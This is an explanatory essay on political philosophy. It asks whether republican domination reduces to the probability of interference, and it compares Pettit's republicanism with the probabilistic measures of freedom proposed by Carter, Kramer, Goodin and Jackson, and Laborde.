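# Whether Domination Reduces to the Probability of Interference

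## What the dispute is about

In political philosophy, domination means being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses that power. Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of domination call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, not a modern party. Philip Pettit has done the most to develop this view. Its liberal critics, chiefly Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer, and Robert Goodin with Frank Jackson, reply that power over a person affects that person's freedom only through the interference it makes likely. The example the two camps argue over most is the slave of a benevolent master.

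The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard version of the example. A master has a legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, and he could start whipping them tomorrow for no reason. But he happens to be well-meaning, and for the most part he leaves them alone. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit makes the master gullible as well, so that the slave can easily outwit him.

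Republicans hold that a slave whose master lets him act as he likes is still unfree, because he can do so only while the master is willing and has no means of holding the master to it. Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English writer whom Pettit quotes in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002), wrote that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is a slave, as is one who serves the worst. On this view, the slave would be freer if his master had less power, but not if his master were kinder.

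On the liberal view defended by Carter and Shnayderman (2018) in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, a slave whose master does not interfere with him is normally less free than someone who is not a slave, because he is much more likely to face interference later: his master may change his mind, sell him or die. Carter and Shnayderman do accept that he is freer than the slave of a master who interferes, a comparison that many republicans find absurd. But he would be virtually as free as anyone else only if it were almost certain that his master would never interfere whatever the slave tried, never pass him to another owner, and never die without having arranged his release. Carter and Shnayderman call that scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

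The two sides agree that almost any real slave is badly unfree, but they disagree about why, and about the extreme case of a master who is almost certain not to interfere. Liberals think the slave's unfreedom shrinks with the chance of interference and nearly disappears as that chance approaches zero, while republicans think it remains as long as the master keeps his power.

### Interference, negative liberty and domination

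In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering in someone's choice as removing one of the options, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), or misrepresenting it. A credible threat to do any of these also counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the three with a bicycle. Someone who wrecks it by driving over it removes the owner's option of riding. Someone who slashes a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Someone who persuades a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. Pettit also requires the interfering agent to act knowingly, so a landslide that blocks the road does not interfere with anyone.

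Carter and Kramer work with a narrower notion, prevention. They start from negative liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints, and they count as constraints only what other people do to make an act impossible. Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007) uses the example of a neighbour's garden wall. A person who cannot climb the wall because it is three metres high is unfree to enter the garden, but if it is two metres high and the person can get over it with a huge effort, they are free to enter. A person is likewise free to go through an open door even under a credible threat of death for doing so.

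That last verdict sounds odd, but Carter's reason for it is that threats and offers both work on the will by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will normally keep a driver out of it more reliably than a $10 fine, and liberals do not want to say that the offer takes away the driver's freedom. Threats still reduce a person's overall freedom on Carter and Kramer's measure, because they close off combinations of acts, such as entering the garden and then going home alive. The choice between the two notions makes little difference in the slave's case, because a master who is allowed to whip his slaves is also allowed to chain them up.

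Pettit's best-known definition of domination comes from his 1997 book *Republicanism* and is quoted in Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020). By this definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that the first (1) has a capacity to interfere with the second, (2) can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and (3) can do so in at least some of the choices open to the second.

The republican case depends mostly on the idea of capacity. Republicans define domination by what the master can do, regardless of whether he is willing to do it. But the capacity must be more or less ready for use. Gädeke explains that a villain who owns a gun but has left it at home does not yet dominate the people in the park, and neither does a man who is carrying a gun without knowing it.

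In 2002 Pettit called a power of interference "arbitrary" when nothing forces its holder to follow the avowed or readily avowable interests of the person subject to it, so that the holder can interfere as he himself decides. More recently he has preferred "uncontrolled" or "unchecked". "Arbitrary" does not mean random, since a slave who has learned to predict his master's every mood still has a master, and Pettit does not use it to mean unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Republicanism* repeats his example of interference that is not arbitrary. Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only with at least twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses her that evening, he interferes on her instructions and so has no arbitrary power over her.

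The third clause limits domination to particular choices. An employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about politics has dominating power over what the worker says at election time. On Pettit's account, this is true even if the employer lets everyone say what they like, because the worker then speaks by permission. It does not imply that the employer dominates the worker in choices the employer cannot affect.

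Interference and domination can therefore occur together, separately, or not at all, and Pettit ranks the four combinations. He considers having neither best and having both worst. He ranks interference without domination, as under a fair and properly controlled law, above domination without interference, as with the slave of a benevolent master. A liberal who tracks only the likelihood of prevention has no reason to rank the middle two in that order as a general rule, because a strict law may well block more of what a person might try than a lazy master does.

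### Possible worlds and conditional probabilities

Republicans state their view in terms of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that things might have been. In the actual world the master lets the slave walk into town, but in another possible world he wakes up in a bad temper and has the gate locked. Republicans say the slave's good fortune is not robust, meaning that he loses it in worlds where the master's wishes are different.

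A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens given that another does. Suppose a slave tries to leave the estate on one day in a hundred, and the overseer stops nine attempts in ten. The chance that he stops her on any given day is 0.9 per cent, but the chance that he stops her if she tries is 90 per cent.

Liberals use the conditional probability of interference, meaning its probability if a person attempts the action. Republicans at first accused them of looking only at interference that actually takes place, which would mean that a slave too frightened to approach the gate counts as free to leave. Carter and Shnayderman point out that liberals have always asked what would happen if a person tried something. Like republicans, liberals consider possible interference, but they weight each possibility by this probability. Republicans reject the weighting, at least for what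 an already powerful party might decide to do.

The benevolent master is the hard case because the probability that he will interfere is low even if the slave tries to leave. He would open the gate if she asked, but he still has the same legal power to lock it. Facts about what would happen if she tried to leave cannot settle whether that power still makes her unfree.

### Three meanings of "reduces to"

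The question of whether domination reduces to the probability of interference is ambiguous, and Carter drew attention to part of the ambiguity. In a 2008 chapter, *How Are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, he defends what he calls the "equivalent-judgements thesis", which holds that a republican and a liberal may define freedom differently and still give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, or whether a given person has lost freedom. They might agree because one of the things they are talking about reduces to the other, or because the two are distinct but occur together in practice. Carter admits that his earlier criticism of the republicans did not make this distinction clear.

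His distinction yields two claims. The identity claim is that domination is the same thing as a raised probability of interference. The equal-verdict claim is that domination and probable interference are different things, but judgments of freedom based on either agree in practice. We can add a value claim, which is that the interference domination makes likely explains whatever is bad about domination.

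A person can hold one of these claims and reject another. Suppose two tenants, Ann and Ben, live in a town where some landlords may enter their tenants' flats whenever they like and others must ask first. Ann and Ben have learned from years of complaints that the landlords who may walk in are almost always the ones who do. If they rank the town's flats by the landlord's power, and then by the chance of an intrusion, they get the same list, so they both accept the equal-verdict claim. They both reject the identity claim, because they can imagine a landlord who has the right to walk in and is certain never to use it. They disagree about the value claim. Ben minds the landlord's power only because of the visits, and he would stop minding if he became sure that there would be none. Ann would still mind, because she objects to having her home to herself only with someone else's permission.

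The identity claim is the strongest of the three. If it were true, the two ways of judging freedom would have to agree, and the value claim would very probably be true too. But the two weaker claims do not imply the identity claim. Ben shows that someone can accept both and still think that a power is different from a probability.

The claims are also tested by different kinds of evidence, so the benevolent master is not an equally strong objection to each. A single coherent counterexample, however fanciful, refutes the identity claim. Its defender must say either that a master who would never interfere does not dominate, or that there could not be such a master. The equal-verdict claim is about practice, so no number of fanciful cases can refute it. Carter and Shnayderman's remark about how unrealistic this case is therefore counts as a proper defence of the equal-verdict claim, but not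 of the identity claim. We can test the value claim by supposing that interference has become as unlikely for the slave as for anyone else, and asking whether he still has something to complain of. People's intuitions differ here, and much of the literature consists of attempts to say what the remaining complaint would be.

Most participants' views fit under these headings, though few of them use the headings themselves. Waldron (2007), in *Pettit's Molecule*, comes closest to the identity claim. In a passage quoted by Gädeke, he writes that with the idea of a capacity to interfere we are only "figuring out the probability of its occurrence". Carter and Kramer defend the equal-verdict claim. As Goldwater notes, they concede that on their account the slave's being interfered with is a matter of likelihood and contingent fact, not conceptual necessity. This concession is compatible with the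 equal-verdict claim but would be awkward for someone who held the identity claim. Carter, writing with Shnayderman, also accepts the value claim, since they propose to explain the worry about domination by its effects on negative freedom. Goodin and Jackson, who think that concern for freedom should follow the probability of interference, are also closest to the value claim. Pettit rejects all three claims. He thinks that the verdicts differ in the case of the benevolent master's slave, and that domination does a harm of its own by depriving a person of "the ability to command attention and respect". Gädeke agrees with him about that harm but gives it more weight. She thinks domination depends on social structures that give some people a lower standing than others, so a mugger who merely has the upper hand for five minutes in a park need not dominate anyone.

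## Measuring unfreedom by the likelihood of interference

The equal-verdict claim compares how free people are, so its defenders need a way to measure a person's overall freedom. Carter proposed one in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), which the introduction to an interview with him, *Grounding Equal Freedom*, describes as the first book-length treatment of the problems of measuring freedom. Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* followed in 2003. In 2008 both men used their measures to argue against the republicans, Carter in *How Are Power and Unfreedom Related?* and Kramer in *Liberty and Domination*. Their accounts differ in places, but both start from single acts that other people prevent, then consider combinations of acts, and weight each combination by the chance that someone would block it.

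### What counts as prevention

The starting point is two postulates from Kramer's *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010). A person is free to do something if and only if he is able to do it. He is unfree to do it if and only if other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, prevent him from doing it whether or not he tries, and he would otherwise be able to do it. Because dispositions count, a slave is already unfree to leave if an overseer is ready to lock the gate as soon as she walks towards it, even before she moves or he touches the gate.

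Kramer counts some things that a person cannot do as neither freedoms nor unfreedoms. He cannot run a mile in under three minutes, for example, but nobody is stopping him, so he calls this a mere inability. He needs this category because he measures overall liberty with a fraction that has a person's freedoms on top and both freedoms and unfreedoms underneath. Mere inabilities have no limit, since someone who cannot fly round the Milky Way once also cannot fly round it twice, and so on. If they counted as unfreedoms, the bottom of the fraction would be infinite for everyone. Carter, for simplicity, treats anyone who is not unfree to do something as free to do it. The difference hardly affects the slave, because both count whatever the master prevents as unfreedom.

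Neither account makes freedom depend on what the person wants. Carter imagines the Australian government fencing off the entire outback. A resident of Milan then becomes unfree to enter it, even if he never thought of going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if being free meant being able to do what one wants, people could make themselves freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Liberals of this kind therefore ask whether others would prevent a person from doing whatever she *might* want to do. They also ignore the intentions of whoever prevents her. Pettit counts only deliberate interference, but on Kramer's account someone who closes off an option by accident also makes people unfree.

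For Carter, a person is unfree to do something if she would fail at it, even trying her best, because of what other people do. He applies this test to two cases of ignorance. In the first, which he takes from Kramer, a woman is locked in a room whose door opens only if she types 200 digits in the right order. She does not know the code, so she would fail if she tried, and is therefore unfree to leave. In the second, the door is unlocked but someone has told her that it is locked. If she tried the handle she would walk out, so she is free to leave but does not know it. Pettit, who counts misrepresenting an option as interference, would say that the lie takes away some of her freedom.

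### Acts that a person can do together

Carter distinguishes specific freedoms from overall freedom. A specific freedom is the freedom to do one particular act at a particular time and place, such as leaving this room in ten minutes. Overall freedom is an aggregate of a person's specific freedoms and unfreedoms, and it is what people mean when they say that one person or society is freer than another. Carter thinks it worth measuring because freedom has a value beyond that of the particular things one is free to do. For example, people cannot predict what they will later want or believe, so they have reason to keep options open without knowing which ones they will need.

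Counting only the single acts open to a person would give the wrong total. Carter remarks that he could probably shoot a policeman on any one of three successive days, but is probably not free to do so on all three, because someone would lock him up after the first. He then compares P, who can do only one of the acts x, y and z, with Q, who can do them in any combination. Each has three specific freedoms, but Q is clearly freer, because P has only three sets of acts available and Q has seven: the three single acts, the three pairs, and all three together.

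Kramer calls options "conjunctively exercisable" when a person can exercise all of them, either at once or one after another. Carter and Shnayderman illustrate the idea with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to a railway network. A choice at one junction may lead to a main line with many further branches or into a siding.

Carter and Kramer can explain how a threat reduces freedom without preventing any single act, because they count the sets of acts a person can perform together. When a highwayman demands "your money or your life", the victim can still keep the money or stay alive by handing it over, but cannot do both. Violence that prevents an act removes every set containing that act, while a threat removes only some of them. So carrying out a threat takes away more freedom than making it, and a severe threat takes away more than a mild one.

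The highwayman's readiness to shoot removes the sets of options, and his words are only evidence of that readiness. A slave whose master would beat her for answering back has lost the freedom to answer back and go unbeaten, whether or not he has ever threatened her. On this account, masters who never need to make threats still reduce their slaves' freedom. A bluff takes away no freedom, even if the victim obeys it. Carter accepts this result but thinks it matters little in politics, because people who do not carry out their threats cannot hold power over large numbers of people for long.

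The same reasoning applies to powers that involve no force. An employer who sacks a worker for talking about politics does not physically prevent her from doing anything, but Carter points out that someone who loses her income loses the means of getting other people to let her do things. Suppose that if she spoke out, her employer would sack her, that she then could not pay for a flight, and that without a ticket the airline's staff would very probably stop her from boarding. If each step is true, she is already unfree to speak out and then take the flight, even though she keeps quiet and keeps her job. The steps are seldom certain, however, and Carter says that the length of the chain should affect how likely we think the final prevention is.

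### Where probability enters

Carter introduces probability by comparing another pair of people, R and S. If R attempts a given set of acts, there is a 99 per cent chance that someone will stop him. For S, the chance is 1 per cent. Other things being equal, it would be very odd to call them equally free, but a measure that recorded only whether someone *could* stop them would have to.

Carter's formula, which he states in words, is as follows. Take all the sets of acts that a person could in theory do together. Multiply each set by the probability that someone else would make it impossible if the person attempted it, and add up the results. He calls the total the person's "overall degree of expected preclusion". If each set counts equally, p₁ is the probability that someone would block the first set, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to the last set, n, then:

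expected preclusion = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This is a measure of unfreedom, so a higher total means less freedom. A simple way of turning it into a score for freedom between 0 and 1 is to divide by the number of sets and subtract the result from 1:

overall freedom = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose other people are certain to block P whenever he tries to combine two or more of his three acts, and no one ever blocks Q. Four of the seven sets are combinations, so P's expected preclusion is 4 and his score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Q's expected preclusion is 0 and his score is 1.

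Because the probabilities in the formula are conditional, a set of acts that a person would never try counts as much as one she tries every day.

The formula does not specify which sets of actions a person could do "in theory". Carter has suggested that this might mean logically possible, technologically possible or possible under the laws of nature, while Kramer ties it to what the person could do if others did not prevent it. The formula also leaves open whether some sets should count for more than others. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, notes that Kramer uses "evaluative multipliers", which can give extra weight to important liberties such as freedom of speech, while Carter keeps such judgments out of the measurement. Finally, the formula takes the probabilities as given and does not specify whose estimate should count, a question that Goodin and Jackson take up.

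Liberals also disagree about whether probability makes a specific freedom a matter of degree. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a guard will lock a woman in a room at noon. Some would say that her freedom to leave at one o'clock is 0.7. Braham (2006), in *Measuring specific freedom*, takes this approach, measuring the freedom to do a particular thing by its "conditional probability of success". Others say that she will be either free or unfree to leave, and that 0.7 is only the probability that she will be free. Markoc (2011), in *A Critique of the Republican Conception of Freedom*, finds this yes-or-no view in Carter's 1999 book. Boccacci, citing Kramer, describes a version in which a person is either free or unfree to do something now, and probability applies only to later acts.

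Overall freedom is a matter of degree on both views. The expected number of heads in nine coin tosses is 4.5, although each toss lands either heads or tails. Similarly, a person can have an expected total of freedoms even if she either has or lacks each one. Carter and Shnayderman say their argument works with either view. The woman's 0.7 counts toward the total on both, so the choice between them need not affect any comparison of overall freedom.

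Whether specific freedoms come in degrees affects what a liberal should say about a slave's freedom to perform a single act. Suppose her master would almost certainly open the gate if she asked. If specific freedoms come in degrees, she is slightly less than fully free to go through it. If they do not, she is almost certainly free to go through it, and that freedom is no different in kind from anyone else's. Her slavery then affects only her overall freedom. A republican will reject both descriptions because the master can still lock the gate.

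### A journey under an overseer

In a much simplified example of how the measure works, Dora lives in a district whose overseer can stop anyone from leaving. She is planning a journey, and before she sets out she can speak out against him or keep silent, and flatter him or not, which gives her four courses of action. A citizen of the next district, where no one has such a power, has the same four courses of action, each with a small risk that someone will unlawfully block the road.

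| Course of action | Chance that someone stops Dora | Chance that someone stops the citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Speak out, do not flatter | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Speak out and flatter | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Keep silent, do not flatter | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Keep silent and flatter | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Average chance of going unhindered** | **0.645** | **0.98** |

Dora always keeps silent and flatters, so the overseer stops her on about one journey in fifty, which is also how often someone stops the citizen. A measure that counted only actual interference would rate them equally free. But Dora's expected preclusion is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 1.42, and the citizen's is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. Dividing each figure by four and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.645 for Dora and 0.98 for the citizen.

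The figure of 0.645 has no significance in itself. A full calculation would cover very many sets, including everything the overseer might stop Dora from doing after she came home, and it might not weight the four courses equally. But Dora still ranks as less free than the citizen under any weighting that gives any weight to at least one of the three courses she avoids.

Dora is almost as free as the citizen to make the journey itself, since she has a way of travelling that will almost certainly succeed. But she lacks the freedom to travel and also speak her mind, or to travel without flattering anyone. On Kramer's account, domination likewise leaves a person unable to exercise her liberty to defy the dominant party together with her liberty to do the things that his punishment would prevent.

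Dora's own behaviour makes no difference to her score. It would still be 0.645 if she spoke out every time and hardly ever got away, or if she had come to enjoy flattering the overseer and no longer had anything to say against him. The republicans' original complaint therefore doesn't apply to this version of liberalism, since they objected that liberals look only at actual interference and so miss the burden of caution and flattery. Kramer allows that some earlier liberals may have thought only the actual use of force reduces freedom, but he says the view "does not pass muster" among their successors.

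The measure also captures most of republicans' other concerns about living under a master. A slave has to watch her master's moods because they affect the chance that he will stop her. The risk that he will change his mind or sell her raises the probability of interference with whatever she might try next year. Carter and Shnayderman argue that these effects are enough to explain the worry about precariousness and constant fear.

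Carter gives another reason to explain what is wrong with domination by its effects on freedom, rather than define freedom as the absence of domination. Liberals and republicans both want to limit certain kinds of power for the sake of freedom. If freedom means the absence of those kinds of power, he argues, limiting them increases freedom by definition, so freedom cannot be a reason for limiting them. If freedom instead means that others do not prevent us from acting, we have to find out which kinds of power reduce it, and the findings can give us a reason to limit them.

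Republicans can reasonably reply that if having no master is valuable in itself, then the fact that someone has a master is already a reason to do something about it, even if we can't show that the master causes some separate harm. Carter's argument will persuade people who already think that the badness of domination must come from something more basic, but republicans deny this claim about value. His approach is also weaker in that it makes the link between power and unfreedom an empirical one, which may fail in some cases.

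### A power that is unlikely to be used on any course

Suppose a new overseer takes over Dora's district. He has the same power to stop anyone from leaving, and no one can hold him accountable for using it. But he does not care about flattery or what people say about him, and the chance that he will stop Dora is 0.02 on each of the four courses. Her score rises from 0.645 to 0.98, the same as the citizen's, although the overseer's power over her has not changed.

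On this account, two people are equally free whenever others are equally likely to block each of the sets of acts in question. The risk to the citizen is low because no one has the right to stop her and the law deters most people from trying, while the risk to Dora is low because of the new overseer's temperament. The formula contains only the probabilities, so this difference cannot affect the result.

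The account misses fewer cases than the phrase "benevolent master" suggests, because the probability of interference has to be low on every course of action, including those Dora would never take. A master who is kind to obedient slaves but would have a runaway brought back does not meet this condition. The probability also has to stay low in the future, so a sale or the master's death must be unlikely to put the slave under someone harsher. On this account, a 2 per cent chance that the overseer will stop Dora still reduces her freedom, but only as much as a 2 per cent chance that anyone else will stop her.

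Kramer accepts the consequence. He imagines a man who is strong enough to subdue his neighbours but resolutely unwilling to do so. Kramer writes that the man's might "does not lessen anyone else's overall liberty significantly", and he thinks republicans distort the case by saying otherwise. Republicans reply that Dora still travels only because the overseer lets her.

Boccacci takes a position between them. He keeps the liberal definition of freedom and agrees that a power no one is likely to use may leave the *quantity* of a person's freedom unchanged. But he argues that her freedom still suffers, because domination also makes the freedom she has less valuable. If he is right, Carter and Kramer and the republicans could all be correct, the first two about how much freedom Dora has under the new overseer and the republicans that something is wrong with it.

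## Fear, and whose estimate of the probability counts

Carter's formula requires the probability that someone would block each set of acts, and people can disagree widely about it. A frightened person may estimate it far higher than the crime statistics suggest, and a trusting person far lower. Goodin and Jackson discuss fear and probability together in *Freedom from Fear* (2007) and argue that anyone who cares about freedom should care about how probable interference is.

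### Three strategies for protecting freedom

Goodin and Jackson compare three strategies for protecting freedom. Actualism considers only interference that actually happens. Possibilism considers all interference that could happen, and gives improbable interference as much weight as likely interference. Probabilism considers the same possibilities but weights each by its probability.

Nobody can follow actualism in advance. A woman choosing between two routes home does not know whether anyone will rob her on either. If she takes the one where thieves rob one walker in five and gets home safely, an actualist has to say that the route did not reduce her freedom, although anyone advising her beforehand would have told her to take the other. Possibilism also does not help her choose, because someone could rob her on either route. A probabilist would tell her to take the safer one.

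Goodin and Jackson give governments the same kind of advice. They think it a mistake to spend heavily on ruling out remote dangers when the money would do more against more likely ones. For example, a town of 10,000 people might be able to afford only one of two reforms. Better street lighting would cut each resident's yearly risk of robbery from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, preventing an average of 100 robberies a year. A new court would take away the mayor's legal power to seize people's property. The chance that he will use this power against any given resident in a year is one in a million, so the court would prevent an average of 0.01 seizures a year. A probabilist chooses the lighting unless a seizure is at least 10,000 times as bad as a robbery. A possibilist chooses the court because it would make a lawful seizure impossible, whereas people could still commit robbery under better lighting.

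Republicans will object that the residents keep their property only as long as the mayor lets them, and that street lights don't change that. A probabilist can answer that the one-in-a-million estimate covers only this mayor, and that a realistic estimate for the next fifty years, which would include the mayor's successors, might favour the court. That may well be right, but the case for the court then depends on how mayors are likely to behave. Pettit judges most dangers by their probability, but not the choices of someone who already has the power to interfere, so his view is neither possibilism nor full probabilism.

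In *Freedom and probability* (2008), his reply to Goodin and Jackson, Pettit also objects that they recommend a strategy without first saying what freedom is. A doctor who tells patients to guard against diseases in proportion to their likelihood has not told them what a disease is. Similarly, people who define freedom differently could all be probabilists. Someone who defines it as the absence of interference would try to minimise the expected amount of interference, while a republican could try to minimise the expected number of people who have masters. Only the republican would see no gain in freedom when a kind master replaces a cruel one. So even if probabilism is the right strategy, it does not follow that the slave of a benevolent master is free.

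### Chance, evidence and belief

A probabilist also has to say what "probability" means. It could mean the objective chance of interference, how often interference happens in similar cases, how likely it is on the evidence, or how likely the threatened person believes it to be.

*The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington 2019) distinguishes a person's actual chance of keeping some good, her own estimate of that chance, and how calm she feels. An undocumented migrant who takes medication for anxiety may feel calm while thinking she is quite likely to lose her job or her home. Fear usually involves both a belief and a feeling, but only the belief contains an estimate of probability, so here "afraid" means thinking that interference is likely.

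Risk and fear can combine in four ways. In one town, the postmaster burns nine in ten of the letters that criticise the mayor. Elena lives there, and her neighbours have told her about it. Farid has just moved in and has heard nothing. In the next town, the postmaster delivers everything, but a newspaper has printed a forged confession in which he admits to burning letters. Greta lives there and has read the confession and believes it. Hugo lives there too, but he never reads the newspaper and trusts the post.

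| Person | Chance that the postmaster burns a critical letter | Likelihood on the person's own evidence | Likelihood the person believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena (risk and fear) | High | High | High |
| Farid (risk, no fear) | High | Low | Low |
| Greta (fear, no risk) | Low | High | High |
| Hugo (neither) | Low | Low | Low |

All three readings imply that Elena lacks the freedom to send a critical letter, or has very little of it, and that Hugo has it. If objective chance counts, Farid also lacks this freedom and Greta has it. If the person's own belief or evidence counts, Farid has it and Greta lacks it. People who reason badly may hold beliefs that don't fit their evidence. Elena's brother has heard the same stories she has but refuses to believe them, so he doesn't think interference is likely even though his evidence suggests it is.

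Few people would accept what follows from the belief reading. It implies that the postmaster in Elena's town could make her freer by convincing her that he had stopped burning letters, even while he went on burning them, and that a secretive censor would take away less freedom than an open one.

Carter and Kramer have to use objective chance, since they ask what would happen if a person tried. Greta is therefore free to write and Farid is not, just as the woman who wrongly believes that her door is locked is free to leave. But Herington notes that if the laws of nature are deterministic, the chance of any future event is already either zero or one. A probabilist could then ask only whether the postmaster would burn the letter, not how likely he is to burn it. Herington thinks we have good reason to treat the future as open. Anyone who would rather not rely on that can use frequencies instead,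 but must then decide which cases to count. The postmaster burns nine in ten critical letters, but he may burn hardly any that come from his friends, or all of those in a handwriting he recognises.

The evidence reading suits Goodin and Jackson better, because they are offering a strategy, and people can only act on the evidence they have. But it matters whose evidence we use, because Farid's letter is safe on his own evidence but not on the evidence his neighbours could give him.

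### Fear of the police, and of the park at dusk

Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, applies these questions to two groups. In the United States and France, many young men from racial minorities live in fear that the police will arrest them arbitrarily or even kill them. In London, many women avoid running at dusk because they fear sexual assault. Laborde asks whether they are unfree because they feel unfree, even if an attack is improbable.

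A probabilist may say that such fears are irrational. Laborde cites a count of 102 unarmed black people killed by American police in 2015. There were roughly 40 million black Americans, so the average risk that year was about one in 400,000. If freedom declines in proportion to risk, a risk of that size hardly reduces it. Laborde compares this figure with the roughly 70 lynchings of black people a year during the Jim Crow era of legal segregation, and finds the similarity eerie. But the black population was only about 10 million in 1910, so the risk per person from lynching was nearly three times the 2015 risk. The comparison helps explain why black parents are afraid, but it does not show that the danger is as great as it was.

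Republicans cannot simply answer that an attack is possible, because anyone could be attacked. Laborde's answer starts from a definition of domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will". To dominate someone, a powerful person must be able to count on others to help him, or at least look away, if he decides to interfere. A slave owner can, because other owners will support him and no court will prosecute him for mistreating his slaves. His slaves are therefore fully dominated, however unlikely he is to hurt them. An opportunistic mugger in a country with effective laws has no reason to expect help and good reason to expect punishment, so he dominates nobody, even if he occasionally gets away with a robbery.

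The police officer falls between the two. The law forbids him to attack a young man without cause, but he may have reason to think that his colleagues would condone it and his superiors would cover it up. A man who harasses a runner may similarly rely on prejudices about women's sexual availability to escape punishment. Whether such men have this power on a given evening depends on who is nearby and on local norms. Laborde calls this "contingent domination" and accepts that freedom in these cases depends on probability.

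But the chance that the officer could get away with an attack is different from the chance that he would attack if he could. Suppose that the officers in one patrol in four would cover for each other, and that an officer with cover attacks in one encounter in 10,000. If we ignore attacks by officers without cover, the chance of an attack in any one encounter is one in 40,000. Someone who calls the young man's fear irrational is judging it by that figure. Laborde says that the young man is unfree in proportion to the probability that the officer has the power to attack and get away with it, which is one in four here.

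This is a good answer to the charge that the danger is negligible, but it does less to justify the fear. A young man could reasonably believe both that the police might well get away with attacking him and that they almost certainly will not try. Laborde also does not always distinguish the two probabilities. She defends the women's belief that they face "non-negligible risks of interference", and those risks depend on what would-be attackers are willing to do as well as on what they could get away with.

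### Whether the people at risk know best

Most republicans who accepted a role for probability would use objective probability, since they insist that being unfree is a fact and not a feeling. Laborde thinks they should use the estimate that the threatened person is warranted in making.

Part of Laborde's argument concerns which cases to count. The average citizen's risk is clearly the wrong figure for a young black man. But the figure for young black men in general may also be wrong, because his own risk may depend on his neighbourhood, his clothes or the way he carries himself. There is no obvious point to stop adding detail, and there are no statistics for a description that fits only one man on one evening. She concludes, following the philosopher John Oberdiek, that people have to start with their own estimates and revise them as evidence comes in.

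She also argues that people at risk often have evidence that others lack. Many black American parents give their children "the talk", which covers where to put their hands, how to control their tone of voice and what not to wear when they meet the police. This advice draws on several generations of experience, much of it passed on within black communities, and includes details that general statistics leave out. People who have never needed the advice may dismiss the testimony behind it, so the evidence treated as objective can be biased.

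Laborde holds that a sincere fear counts towards unfreedom only if it is warranted by evidence that can be shared with others. She calls a belief thinly warranted if the person's evidence supports it, and thickly warranted if that evidence is also not false. Greta's fear of the postmaster is only thinly warranted, because the confession was a forgery. Only thick warrant counts towards unfreedom, so Laborde can deny that men who think they suffer "feminist domination" are unfree on that account. She also accepts that women may be wrong to think strangers a greater danger to them than violence at home, though that mistake would not show that the park is safe.

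These arguments give us good reason to ask the people at risk before we estimate the risk. They less clearly support Laborde's further claim that a warranted feeling of unfreedom can be part of what *makes* someone unfree. Suppose a police force has secretly dismissed every officer who would cover up an attack. A young man who doesn't know this still has plenty of true evidence about what the force used to be like. If thick warrant requires only that his evidence is not false, he is unfree, although no officer now has the power he fears. If it also rules out true but misleading evidence, he is free. But then warranted beliefs can hardly ever differ from the facts about who has power, and those facts alone could settle whether he is free. Laborde could reply that when we are uncertain about a single encounter, there are no further facts about its probability that the evidence could fail to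 reflect. That view of probability is controversial, and much of her case depends on it.

Replying to Laborde in *Pluralist Republicanism*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) argues that people who share the worries she is trying to address should have reservations about her solution. He also thinks that republicans should reject one of those worries, the idea that unfreedom consists in a fact of servitude independent of anyone's experience.

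### What differences in risk between groups can explain

A probabilist does not have to call either of these fears irrational. If the police attack members of one group more often than others, its members are less free on any account that tracks probability. The probabilist can also count arbitrary stops, searches and arrests, which are interference too and are far more common than killings.

Liberals care about the conditional probability of interference, so the low overall rate of attacks is also the wrong figure for them to use. Suppose that women in a city go running 100,000 times in a month, and only 1,000 of these runs are in the park after dusk. Men harass the runner on 20 of those 1,000 runs and on 10 of the others. The overall rate is 0.03 per cent, but a woman who runs in the park after dusk faces a risk of 2 per cent. The overall rate is low largely because women avoid the park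 after dusk. Similarly, the number of people the police attack reflects the precautions many people have learned to take.

So liberals can explain most of what seems wrong in Laborde's two cases without appealing to domination. They disagree with her when two people face the same risk from different sources. Suppose a man who runs in the park after dusk has a 2 per cent chance of being mugged, a woman who runs there has the same chance of being harassed, and the mugging would restrict him as much as the harassment would restrict her. A probabilist has to say that the two runners lose the same amount of freedom. On Laborde's view only the woman is dominated, because a man who harasses her can hope for lenient treatment from the police and the courts, and the mugger cannot. A probabilist can agree that this leniency is unjust, and add that it will probably lead to more harassment, but denies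 that it makes her less free than the man while the risks are equal.

The accounts also differ if the risk to young black men falls to the average but officers can still count on their colleagues to cover for them. The probabilist then sees no remaining inequality in freedom, but Laborde still sees one, for much the same reason that republicans think the slave of a benevolent master is unfree.

### Being unfree without knowing it

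Pettit thinks a person can be unfree without knowing it. Herington discusses a parallel question about well-being, whether a risk nobody knows about can make a life worse. In one example, Ava and Bao both have a heart defect that gives them a 30 per cent chance of sudden death each year. Ava knows about hers, but a laboratory mix-up leads Bao's doctors to tell her she is healthy. Carol really is healthy. All three live outwardly identical lives for ten years and then die in a car accident. Ava and Bao were very lucky to live that long, since only about 3 per cent of people with such a defect would. Herington counts Goodin and Jackson among those who think Bao's life was no worse than Carol's, because a risk that nobody knew about and that came to nothing changed neither her circumstances nor her experience.

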